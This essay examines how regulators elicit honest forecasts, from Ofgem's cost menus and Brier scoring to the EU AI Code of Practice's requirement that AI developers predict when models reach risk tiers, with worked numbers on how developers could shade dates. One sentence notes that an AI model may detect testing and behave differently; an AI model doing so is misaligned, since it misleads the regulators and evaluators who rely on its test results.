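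Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), a set of workshop slides, reproduces the matrix for the transmission companies' 2013–21 price control. In it, s is 50% for a forecast of £100m and falls by a quarter of a percentage point for each extra £1m forecast, so s1 is 0.0025. The side payment works out at 8.75 − 0.000625F². The table shows the results for a company that spends £110m.

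| Forecast | Allowance | Share kept | Company's part of the overspend | Side payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100m | £100.0m | 50.0% | −£5.000m | +£2.500m | −£2.500m |
| £110m | £102.5m | 47.5% | −£3.563m | +£1.188m | −£2.375m |
| £120m | £105.0m | 45.0% | −£2.250m | −£0.250m | −£2.500m |

The company loses money in every row because it spends more than the baseline, but it loses least with the accurate forecast. It still has a reason to cut costs. If it could do the work for £100m and forecast that amount, it would gain £2.5m instead of losing £2.375m.

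### Soviet bonuses and two kinds of firm

Soviet central planners tried an early version of this idea. Factory managers earned bonuses for beating output targets, so they understated how much their factories could produce. A reform that began in 1971 let managers choose their own targets and made their bonuses depend on the targets they chose. Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) shows when this would lead managers to report honestly.

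Suppose planners propose a target of 100 tonnes, and managers know that their factory can make 120. The managers earn a bonus of 10 roubles for each tonne they add to the target and 7 for each tonne they produce above it, but lose 13 for each tonne they fall short. If they accept 100 and make 120, they earn 140 roubles. If they promise 120, they earn 200. If they promise 130, they earn 300 but lose 130 for the shortfall, which leaves 170. The scheme rewards accurate forecasts as long as the bonus for adding a tonne to the target is larger than the bonus for producing a tonne above it and smaller than the penalty for falling a tonne short.

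When managers are unsure of their output, the three rates determine how cautious a target they choose. Weitzman shows that they pick the one they expect to meet with probability

(penalty − promised rate) ÷ (penalty − surprise rate).

With the rates above, this is 3 ÷ 6, so they announce a target with an even chance of success. If the penalty rises to 16 roubles, it becomes 6 ÷ 9, and they announce a lower target that they expect to meet two times in three. Planners who ignored this would mistake a deliberately cautious target for a best guess. Weitzman suggested that governments could use the same scheme for projects such as a prototype reactor, where they pay most of any overrun and want to know the likely cost early. His analysis left out the ratchet effect.

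The economists Laffont and Tirole applied menus of contracts to regulated firms whose costs the regulator cannot see. Oxera, a consultancy that advised the water regulator Ofwat on menus, summarises their simplest model in *Menu regulation* (2008). The firm chooses between a fixed price, under which it keeps all its savings, and a contract that reimburses whatever it spends. Suppose the fixed price is £100m. A firm that can do the work for £90m takes the fixed price and makes £10m, while a firm that needs £110m chooses reimbursement. The regulator can then tell the two firms apart, but customers pay £10m more than the efficient firm needs, and the higher-cost firm has no reason to save.

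British regulators were the main users of menus. Ofgem introduced one for electricity distributors' capital spending in 2004 and later extended it to running costs and other networks. Ofwat adopted menus for water companies.

### Why Ofgem dropped the menu

In the transmission matrix, a company that exaggerated its costs by £10m earned only £125,000 less than if it had forecast accurately. That made an accurate forecast the best choice as long as the forecast affected nothing else. But each extra £1m on the baseline was worth about £500,000 to the company, four times what it lost by exaggerating by £10m.

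Suppose the baseline rises by 5p for every £1 the company adds to its forecast. Each £1m of exaggeration then earns the company about £25,000 through the baseline. The penalty for adding another £1m is £2,500 times the number of millions already added, so the company gains by exaggerating until it has added £10m. A very small influence on the baseline is therefore enough to make an otherwise honest forecast about 9% too high.

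Companies' forecasts influenced the baseline. For the electricity distributors, Ofgem started from the upper quartile of the companies' own submissions, the level that the most efficient quarter achieved. Companies that had to resubmit their plans cut them by £743m, and they told the CMA that this lowered Ofgem's own estimate by £625m. The cut benefited customers, as the companies said, but it also suggests that higher submissions would have raised the estimate. A single company had less influence than the whole group, but all of them gained from a higher baseline.

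Oxera points out that a menu is most useful when the regulator knows little about costs. But that is also when the regulator finds it hardest to set a baseline without the companies' help. Oxera warned in 2008 that Ofwat's plan to base part of its baseline on companies' first submissions could encourage them to inflate those submissions. The same problem arises if the regulator uses the forecast to check whether a company can raise enough money, since a higher forecast might earn the company extra revenue.

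Ofgem could have raised the penalty for inaccuracy. Its 2018 slides include a stronger matrix in which s1 is 0.01, so that a £10m error costs the company £500,000. But this requires the share of savings a company keeps to fall faster as its forecast rises, from 80% at £70m to 20% at £130m. A company that honestly forecast £130m would keep only 20p of each £1 it saved, so it would have little reason to look for savings.

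The menu was also hard to follow. It gave the company's forecast a 25% weight in setting its allowance, so companies that exaggerated got a higher allowance, and the side payment then took the benefit away. Ofgem's slides show that a fixed allowance of £100m with different side payments could produce the same totals. The weighting therefore added a calculation and some confusion without changing anyone's incentives.

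Ofgem also changed the terms after the electricity distributors had submitted their plans. It had intended to give no side payment to a company that forecast and spent exactly the baseline. It then cut its cost estimates further, which would have left none of the companies still under review with an upfront reward. It therefore moved the break-even forecast from 100% to 102.9% of the baseline, which cost customers about £290m. British Gas, which pays network charges, appealed, arguing that a reward can't improve plans that companies have already written. Ofgem replied that companies would trust the scheme less next time if late changes wiped out the rewards.

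The change added the same percentage at every forecast, so it did not affect which forecast was best for a company to submit. It could still influence companies' expectations about later price controls, and both sides had a reasonable argument about the direction of that effect. The CMA accepted that Ofgem could make some adjustment but partly upheld the appeal, which reduced the companies' revenue by around £105m, according to Oxera's *Electricity distribution*.

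### Did companies inflate their forecasts anyway?

Ofgem introduced its RIIO framework for price controls in 2013. More than halfway through the first round, it compared the companies' forecasts with what they then expected to spend. The forecasts were higher in every group on its chart, by 1% to 23%. According to Utility Week (2019), Ofgem concluded that the incentive had failed to prevent excessive forecasts and took no account of the quality of companies' plans. The charity Citizens Advice supported removing the incentive, and an energy policy group at the University of Exeter had complained that it let distributors "game the system".

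The payments look lenient towards high forecasts. UK Power Networks forecast costs 13.4% above Ofgem's benchmark. If it then spent only the benchmark amount, its total reward would be £75.3m, or 1.2% of that amount, according to the CMA's figures. An accurate forecast would have earned 1.7%. If the company had spent as much as it forecast, it would have lost £344.6m, so the scheme penalised high costs far more than high forecasts.

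But a gap between forecast and spending doesn't prove exaggeration. The price control paid companies to find savings, so a company that forecast honestly and then found a cheaper method would show the same gap as one that had padded its plan. Ofgem acknowledged that some of the gap could be real efficiency. No one observed how high the forecasts would have been without the menu, either. In the CMA's illustration, exaggerating by 30% is the most profitable choice without the side payment but loses money with it.

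According to Utility Week, SP Energy Networks accepted that the scheme had flaws but wanted Ofgem to improve it rather than abolish it. The company argued that leaving out the companies' forecasts could create unfair differences between their allowances. A steeper matrix and an independent baseline would have answered much of the criticism, but Ofgem had found it difficult to produce an independent baseline. Ofgem had written in 2010 that it might drop the menu if the benefits no longer justified the complexity.

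### Paying for evidence and good plans

Ofgem (2018) proposed replacing the menu with an incentive rate that depends on how confident the regulator is in the cost estimate. A company may keep a large share of any saving if Ofgem can estimate the cost from past spending, other companies' costs or outside prices, but only a small share if Ofgem has to rely on the company's own figure.

In an example from the slides, Ofgem can check £600m of a company's £1,000m forecast. It assigns a rate of 50% to that part and zero to the rest, so the company keeps the weighted average, 30%, of any saving. If the company found outside evidence for the other £400m, its rate would rise to 50%, and it would keep £25m of a £50m saving instead of £15m. The company therefore has a reason to bring evidence that Ofgem can check.

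Averaging weakens the protection because the 30% rate applies to all of the company's costs, including those Ofgem can't check. If the company pads the uncheckable costs by £40m and Ofgem accepts them, the rate drops to 28.8%, but the company still keeps about £11.5m of the padding. With separate rates it would keep none, though it could then gain by booking costs from one category under the other.

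Ofgem also considered Ofwat's method, which has no side payment and rewards low forecasts. A company that forecasts 10% above Ofwat's baseline keeps 40% of any saving and bears 60% of any overspend. If it forecasts 10% below, it keeps 60% of any saving and bears 50% of any overspend. A company whose true cost is 90% of the baseline would gain 6% of the baseline by forecasting 90% but 6.5% by forecasting 80%, so the scheme encourages forecasts that are too low. A company will still hesitate to submit a low forecast if it thinks the regulator will use it to cut the allowance.

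The other replacement is the business plan incentive, which rewards or penalises a company for the plan it submits. In the price control that began in April 2026, Ofgem set the rewards and penalties in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the return on equity. A company loses 20 points if its plan omits required information. The plan's costs can add up to 40 points or subtract up to 20, depending on how efficient and well justified they are. The plan's quality can add or subtract up to 20, depending on how clear the plan is and how ambitious and credible its commitments are.

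Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025), published in December, gives the results for eight companies, six of which received rewards.

| Company | Basis points | Value over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish Power Transmission | +11.8 | +£12.5m |
| Cadent | +10.6 | +£26.1m |
| National Gas | +6.8 | +£9.7m |
| Northern Gas Networks | +3.4 | +£2.0m |
| Scottish Hydro Electric Transmission | +2.6 | +£4.9m |
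| National Grid Electricity Transmission | +0.2 | +£0.7m |
| Wales & West Utilities | −8.3 | −£4.9m |
| SGN | −11.6 | −£16.8m |

Oxera describes the scheme as a "truth-telling incentive", but unlike the menu, it pays companies before anyone knows what the work will cost. A company that submits a padded but well-documented plan can do better than one that submits an honest but poorly documented plan. Oxera's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations* (2025) gives the lowest result as −11.8, but the components in Ofgem's table add up to −11.6.

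The sums are also small compared with what a company can gain from a higher allowance. Gas distributors keep 50% of any saving, so SGN could recover its whole penalty if its allowance contained £34m that it didn't need. The £34m is about 0.2% of the £14.8bn that Ofgem approved for gas distribution.

The result also depends heavily on the regulator's own model. In the draft decision, Northern Gas Networks earned 37.3 points for the costs that Ofgem compared across companies. After Ofgem received updated cost information and found an error in its model, the score fell to −0.4. The difference was worth roughly £22m, or 11 times the company's final reward.

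### Scoring a probability

Some forecasts are probabilities, such as the chance that a dam gate will fail within a year. A regulator can pay for accuracy here too, using a scoring rule, which is a formula that compares the stated probability with what happened. The best-known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

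Suppose a dam owner's engineers believe that the chance of failure is 30%. If the owner reports 30%, the expected score is

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21.

Suppose a firm believes an event has a 30% chance of happening and is scored on the squared error of its forecast, so that a lower score is better. If it reports 30%, its expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If it reports 10%, its expected score is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. In general, a false report raises the expected score by the square of the difference between the reported and the true belief, here 0.2², or 0.04. The menu of contracts also penalises inaccurate cost forecasts in proportion to the squared error.

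A scoring rule makes an honest forecast the firm's best choice only if the firm cares about nothing except its score. Suppose the regulator charges the owner £1m times its score. Reporting 10% when it believes the figure is 30% then costs the owner an extra £40,000 on average. If approval of the dam is worth £50m to the owner and the lower figure makes approval 20 percentage points more likely, the owner gains £10m on average from reporting it.

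To make that lie unprofitable, the regulator would have to charge £250m times the score. An owner that honestly reported 30% would then owe £122.5m if the gate failed, which few firms could pay. Even then, the owner would profit from a smaller lie, because the penalty grows with the square of the error while the benefit grows in proportion to it. If each percentage point cut from the reported risk makes approval one percentage point more likely, the owner gains most by reporting 20%. To keep the lie to a single point, the regulator would have to charge £2.5bn times the score.

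Ofgem's menu could cancel the benefit of exaggeration because Ofgem had written the rule that created it. A regulator could try the same with probabilities by charging the owner £500,000 for each percentage point by which it lowers its reported risk. But the regulator would have to know what approval is worth to the owner and how much the report affects the decision. If the regulator gets either wrong, the owner will still shade its forecast.

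Payments based on accuracy give firms almost no incentive to forecast rare events honestly. Suppose the true chance of a severe accident is 1 in 1,000 and the firm reports 1 in 10,000. If the firm is charged £1m times its Brier score, this tenfold understatement costs it an average of 81p. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the firm gave to the actual outcome, penalises such errors more heavily. With the same £1m multiplier, the understatement would cost about £1,400 on average, which is still trivial for the owner of a nuclear plant.

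Scoring rules are more useful when the forecaster has no stake in the decision. A regulator could pay several independent engineers according to their scores and compare their forecasts with the firm's. It could also ask the firm for many forecasts of minor events, such as equipment failures, and use the scores as a track record. The firm would want to look accurate, but a good record on minor events wouldn't prove that it was honest about the forecast behind the regulator's decision.

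### Sharing the error afterwards

A true-up corrects prices once the outcome is known, so a firm gains less from skewing its forecast. Heathrow's price control for 2022 to 2026 includes a partial true-up called traffic-risk sharing. If passenger numbers differ from the forecast by up to 10%, the airport passes on 50% of the difference in revenue through later charges. It passes on 105% of any difference beyond 10%.

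If the airport with a forecast of 80m passengers and a charge of £12.50 per passenger gets 90m, it collects £125m more than the regulator intended. It returns £50m of the £100m from the first 8m extra passengers, and £26.25m for the £25m from the other 2m, so it keeps £48.75m. If only 70m come, it recovers £76.25m of its £125m loss in the same way.

A sharing rate above 100% can make sense because extra passengers also spend money in shops and car parks, and the airport keeps that income. At that rate, the airport keeps none of the passenger charges from traffic beyond the 10% band. Within the band, sharing only halves the airport's reward for shading its forecast. In 2024, Heathrow handled 5.0m (6%) more passengers than the regulator had forecast. At a charge of about £25 per passenger, that brought in roughly £125m, and the airport could keep half.

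Traffic risk is a good candidate for sharing because the airport can do little to change traffic, which depends mostly on the economy and the airlines. Companies have more control over their costs. For example, a network company could save £10m by renegotiating its contracts, but the negotiations would cost its shareholders £3m that the regulator doesn't reimburse. The table compares this saving with £10m of padding in the allowance.

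| Share of the difference the company keeps | Gain from £10m of padding | Net gain from the £10m saving | Does it renegotiate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no true-up) | £10m | £7m | Yes |
| 50% | £5m | £2m | Yes |
| 20% | £2m | −£1m | No |
| 0% (full true-up) | £0 | −£3m | No |

A full true-up removes the benefit of padding, but it also removes the reason to save, because the regulator sees only that the company spent £10m less than its allowance and can't tell whether it saved the money or padded its forecast. Customers may then pay for waste instead of padding. With the 50% rate for gas distributors, the company renegotiates and customers get half of the saving, but padding remains profitable.

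Regulators can avoid some of this conflict by correcting only the part of a cost that the company doesn't control. Ofgem's slides list volume adjustments for when the amount of work is uncertain and price indexes for when prices are uncertain. Suppose a company receives £2,000 for each home it connects. If it forecasts 10,000 connections and makes 8,000, it gets £16m instead of £20m, so it gains nothing by padding its forecast. If it connects each home for £1,800, it keeps some of the saving. An allowance for wages can follow a national index, so the company still gains if it controls its own pay bill better than other employers.

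The regulator can also tie the money to a particular job. Ofgem gives network companies allowances to protect sites that the government classes as critical. If the government takes a site off its list and the work is no longer necessary, the company must return all unspent money, according to the 2025 decision. This lets the regulator distinguish a company that didn't do the work from one that did it for less, which it couldn't do by comparing total spending.

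One-way true-ups, such as the refunds Missouri requires when a company spends less than it projected, can still encourage padding, although they look tougher on it than two-way ones. If the company has to bear any overspend itself, it will prefer a high forecast, because the extra allowance protects it in a bad year and costs it nothing in a good one. The company also loses its reward for saving, and may spend the surplus on work of little value instead of refunding it.

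All of these corrections move money after the event. Passengers can get an overcharge back through lower charges, although some who paid it will have stopped flying. If a firm has understated the risk of a severe accident, a later payment may compensate the victims, but it can't undo the harm, and the firm may not have enough money to pay.

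## What AI developers forecast for regulators, and their reasons to shade it

The European Union asks developers of the most advanced AI models to predict when those models will become more dangerous. The request is in its July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. These forecasts can affect when a developer has to pay for safeguards and how easily it can justify releasing a model, though no price depends on them.

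The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they can show their compliance in another way. When the European Commission (2025) invited companies to sign, it said it would focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, so a promise to forecast has some legal weight.

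The forecasting duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

### What the Code asks developers to predict

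The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's text. Each signatory writes a safety framework that explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. For each main risk, the signatory defines systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels based mostly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of a tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches the tier that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, a company would need security good enough to stop most attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the company would have to check the identity of anyone who wanted to use the model's advanced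 hacking abilities.

Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the Code requires the developer to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. The estimate is of when the developer will have the model, even if it never releases it. It can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must justify it and explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

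Measure 3.4 requires a second forecast, of the probability and severity of the harm. Developers may give this one entirely in words, such as "moderate", or "unlikely" for the probability and "high" for the impact. One developer might use "unlikely" to mean a 1% chance and another might use it to mean 20%, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that receives the reports, could not tell the difference.

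Under Measure 4.2, a developer may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must also act if it can reasonably foresee that they will soon become unacceptable. A forecast that the next tier is four months away therefore puts much more pressure on the developer to start work on safeguards now than a forecast of two years.

The AI Office gets the full, unredacted framework within five business days of the developer confirming it. The public may get much less, because the Code commits signatories to publishing summaries of their frameworks "as necessary" (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial copy of the Code). The AI Office may therefore hold forecast dates that no outside expert can examine.

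Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. They also keep a changelog that explains each revision. This gives the AI Office a dated series of forecasts, which it would need to build a track record for each developer.

The Code's introduction also says signatories recognise that information on their future plans is "subject to change". This is reasonable, since nobody can promise a research result by a certain date. But it also gives a developer an easy explanation if it predicts a distant date, gets its model approved internally and then brings the date forward. The changelog would show the revision but not whether the developer had expected the earlier date all along.

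### How a developer could shade a date

Suppose a developer's best model can solve hacking challenges that take an expert two hours, and the next tier begins at eight hours. To reach that tier, the length of challenge the model can solve has to double twice. If it doubled every four months over the past year but every seven months over a longer period, the developer can defend a forecast of either eight or 14 months. The developer can also set the tier at 16 hours instead.

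| Start of the next tier | Limit doubles every 4 months | Limit doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8-hour challenges | 8 months away | 14 months away |
| 16-hour challenges | 12 months away | 21 months away |

The developer can move its forecast from 8 months to 21 without using a false figure. The choice of tier is particularly hard to challenge, because the Code leaves it to the developer. METR says that developers are free to use tiers other than its examples. A developer that chooses a higher tier doesn't have to shade its forecast, since an honest estimate of when it will reach that tier is already later.

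Probability distributions give the AI Office more information, but they can also make a shaded forecast look cautious. METR's template leaves blanks for the chance of passing the tier within a given number of months, and for the dates by which the developer thinks it has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of passing it.

Suppose the developer believes these dates are 6, 12 and 24 months away but reports 9, 18 and 36. If the dates follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for waiting times, this lowers the reported chance of passing the tier within a year from 50% to about 23%. If the developer then passes it after 12 months, that single outcome could not show that the forecast was shaded, because it is well inside the reported range of 9 to 36 months.

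### What the forecasts look like in practice

The Code's requirement leaves room for forecasts of very different quality. The examples in this table are invented.

| Form | Example | What the outcome can show |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "A 60% chance by December 2027" | How accurate the developer is, after enough forecasts |
| Range | "Between March and December 2027" | Whether the date fell inside, though a wide range is hard to miss |
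| Argument | "The limit doubles every six months and has to double twice" | Whether the assumed rate was right |
| Bare statement | "We do not expect to reach this tier soon" | Almost nothing |

A developer that completed METR's template would give a number, a range and an argument. But the template shows only how to comply with the rules. In its November 2025 revision, METR added that it does not believe the document reduces risks to acceptable levels or represents what METR would recommend in the absence of regulatory requirements.

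Public frameworks written before the Code are a poor guide to what developers now tell the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the Code's measures with five developers' frameworks. OpenAI's (April 2025) and Anthropic's (May 2025) predate the final Code, and Google has since replaced the version used in the comparison. The overview of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes identifying dangerous levels of capability and detecting when a model reaches them. Detecting that a model has reached a level is a different task from predicting when it will, and a company could be good at only one of them.

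A forecast also means little if the tier is vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

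The scores for analysing and evaluating risk are the most relevant to forecasts. The median was 17%, and a company that copied every best practice would have scored only 28%, the lowest such figure for any part of the assessment. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition. If "severe" has no agreed meaning, a developer can decide afterwards whether its model has reached that level, and so whether its forecast was right.

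Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Outsiders reading those seven companies' frameworks have little reason to think that anyone independent of the people building the models would check a forecast.

The researchers, most of them from the nonprofit SaferAI, used a standard based on an earlier proposal for managing AI risk. They assessed whether each commitment was present on paper, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, so these scores don't measure how accurate or honest the companies are. A company with careful private forecasts and a short public document would score badly. The researchers say that low scores may be natural in such a new field.

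### Pooling the industry's forecasts

A regulator with its own forecast needs the developer's less. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned in 2025 that the AI Office seemed to lack the capacity to forecast. It had few staff, and they constantly faced urgent deadlines, so it was nobody's job to follow developments at the frontier of AI. The experts recommended setting up a foresight unit and expanding the AI safety unit to 100 people.

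Regulators can also get a second opinion by combining the developers' forecasts. A proposal at the signatories' meeting on 27 March 2026 would have had developers make forecasts twice a year, which would be pooled and anonymised. It involved the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions.

Pooling fits the Code's wording, which lets developers take account of surveys, combined forecasts and estimates produced with other companies. But it can't replace their own estimates, because Measure 1.1(2)(c) is about when a particular developer will have a more dangerous model, and an industry average doesn't show that.

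Anonymity could make developers more candid, since neither investors nor rivals would know who had predicted what. Pooling also reduces the effect of any one company's shading. Suppose five developers expect to reach the same level of hacking ability in 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 months, an average of 12. If the leading company reports 11 months instead of 6, the average rises only to 13, and the median stays at 12.

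The AI Office mainly needs to know when the first dangerous model will arrive. The leading company's honest forecast is six months, but averaging all five companies' forecasts would hide that even if nobody shaded. Publishing the five forecasts without names would reveal it, but once the leading company has changed its answer, the earliest forecast is nine months. Pooling forecasts, like Ofgem's cost comparisons, also can't expose a bias that all the companies share.

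Forecasts are also hard to keep anonymous with so few developers. If three developers forecast 6, 12 and 18 months and the organiser publishes only the average of 12, the developer that forecast 6 can work out that its two rivals average 15. If the organiser deletes the names, the AI Office can't track each developer's accuracy. An independent organiser could keep the names and score each developer privately, but the developers would have to trust it with their research plans.

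Averaging the dates in their frameworks would also make sense only if the companies were forecasting the same event, but one company's next tier may start at eight-hour challenges and another's at 16-hour ones.

It is unclear whether the AI Office has taken the proposal further. It chairs the taskforce where signatories discuss how to apply the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered monitoring of models after release, competition from unsafe models, and copyright. The short summary does not mention forecasts.

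### What American state laws require

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, also makes large developers publish safety frameworks that explain, among other things, how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. METR quotes clauses on following industry standards, reviewing risks before a release and using outside assessors. None of these requires a developer to predict when its models will reach a threshold.

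A developer that publishes a forecast takes some legal risk. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception would probably protect a developer that picks the slower of two defensible growth rates, though publishing no date may be safest.

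New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach. The EU Code therefore calls for something that neither state does.

### Different audiences reward different forecasts

Utilities can gain from a low demand forecast in one case and a high one in another. AI developers are in a similar position because they describe the same technology to people who will react to it in opposite ways.

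| Audience and subject | Direction that benefits the developer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, date of the next tier | Later | The developer can put off paying for safeguards |
| AI Office, risk from a new model | Lower | It is easier to justify a release |
| Investors, speed of progress | Faster | Expected future revenue raises the company's value |
| Governments, rules that would burden rivals | Sooner and more dangerous | The case for the rules looks stronger |
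| AI Office, rivals' models | Sooner and less safe | The developer can argue that holding back would not help |

The last row arises from what CADE calls "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer consider making its own models more capable because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. At the July meeting, the AI Office stressed that developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A developer that wants to use such a clause gains by exaggerating the danger from its rivals. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure their risks against one another, standards could fall across the industry.

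How much a developer gains from predicting a later date depends on what it would lose if the dangerous model arrived early. Suppose better security costs €20m now, and the developer privately sees a 50% chance of needing it within a year. If the security isn't ready by then, the developer will have to delay a release, at a cost of €60m. The expected cost of waiting is €30m, so the developer will pay for the security now and has little reason to hide the date. If the delay would cost only €30m, the expected cost falls to €15m and the developer would rather wait. Telling the AI Office that the chance is 23% would then make waiting easier to defend.

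This calculation leaves out the harm to others if somebody steals the model. The developer may not have to pay for that harm, so its decision to wait could be the wrong one for the public.

Developers have other reasons to be honest, including the risk that staff who know the internal estimates will disclose them. Developers may also sincerely believe forecasts that suit them. In October 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay for the general public that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, and asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips.

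The firmer date suited the request for export controls, which are more urgent if powerful AI is close and would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But the two statements were five months apart, and the company may have become more confident as AI progressed. The example still shows that developers don't always tell governments that danger is far away. Whether they have reason to forecast an earlier or a later date depends on what the government might do with the forecast.

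### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI has made one of the clearest dated predictions by any AI developer. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that it might completely fail at this.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in its post *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal, the intern. It defined the intern as a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

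By OpenAI's own account, the date it gave the public was accurate. That is some evidence against the idea that developers always promise investors progress too soon. But the date was a goal as well as a forecast, and OpenAI could devote staff and computing power to meeting it, much as a network company can make its cost forecast come true by spending its whole allowance. OpenAI also defined the goal and measured whether it had been met.

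The definition leaves room for judgement about how much help an intern may need. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Suppose a system completes 60 of 100 tasks, but people have to step in on 35 of those 60. Its success rate is 60% if help is allowed and 25% if it isn't. Either figure could fairly describe an intern, since human interns need help too, but a regulator deciding how far AI can speed up its own development would want both.

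OpenAI describes a related ability to a different audience in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "high" threshold for AI self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The framework requires OpenAI to have stronger safeguards in place for a model that reaches this threshold.

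OpenAI's description of an AI intern is based on the length of the tasks it can do, and its description of a mid-career engineer on the benefit to researchers. A system that does several days' work for every researcher might therefore qualify as both, even though an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer. If a system met only the first description, OpenAI could truthfully announce an intern and deny having an engineer.

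Investors have reason to welcome a developer's automated intern, but a system equivalent to a mid-career engineer would bring the developer new obligations. OpenAI therefore has a motive to interpret the first description generously and the second strictly, though this does not show that it did so. The most useful comparison would be with the dates OpenAI gave the AI Office for its next tier of self-improvement, but the Code does not require OpenAI to publish those dates in full.

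## Weighing an AI developer's capability and risk forecasts

There are already published proposals for checking an AI developer's forecasts. Stelling and colleagues want developers to include a safety margin in their danger thresholds, because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) recommends regular outside assessment of the risks from AI that companies use internally. Anthropic has promised to admit "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company.

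Other methods include grading how well a forecast is supported, weighting it by the developer's expected bias, and rewarding accuracy. These methods come from regulating utilities, banks and nuclear reactors, so applying them to AI developers is an extrapolation.

### Grading the evidence and repeating the tests

US utility commissions start from recorded costs and give no weight to unsupported guesses. An AI regulator could similarly judge a developer's forecast date by the evidence behind it.

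| Support for the date | Nearest equivalent in a rate case | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "We do not expect this soon" | A bare guess | No weight |
| A research director's opinion | An executive's judgement | No weight unless the developer shows the data behind it |
| Growth in past test scores | A trend | Some weight, if the tests are comparable |
| A method that correctly predicted earlier models' scores | A documented method | More weight |
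| A training run under way | A signed contract | Good evidence of when a model will exist, weaker evidence of what it will be able to do |
| Test results for a finished model | A recorded cost | Replaces the forecast if an outsider can repeat the test |

Test results are less solid than recorded costs such as payroll, because an AI model's score depends on the tools and computing power the tester gives it. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found it plausible that the model could reliably do hour-long software tasks with very expensive support, such as a vote among 1,000 attempts. METR did not think this made the model dangerous, since the method was impractical and hour-long tasks were still too easy to matter.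 The difference still affects forecasts, because one that starts from an hour reaches the next tier sooner than one that starts from 30 minutes.

A regulator can repeat the developer's test unchanged, as it would with a cost model, and then rerun it with better tools and more computing power. Unlike a gas pipe under inspection, though, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently from normal. If the forecast is about a model that doesn't exist yet, the regulator can check only the starting point and the assumed rate of progress.

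### Combining two dates

Suppose that a developer has just reached one tier of hacking ability. Outside trends suggest that it will reach the next in 10 months, with a standard deviation of 4 months. The developer forecasts 24 months. The regulator expects the developer's dates to be 6 months too late on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and expects honest error with a standard deviation of 4. The formula for combining two estimates gives the developer's forecast a weight of

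4² ÷ (4² + 6² + 4²) = 16 ÷ 68 = 0.24.

Subtracting the expected 6-month bias from 24 months leaves 18 months. The revised estimate is 10 + 0.24 × (18 − 10), or about 12 months, with a typical error of 3.5 months. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the tier has a one-in-ten chance of arriving within about 7 months.

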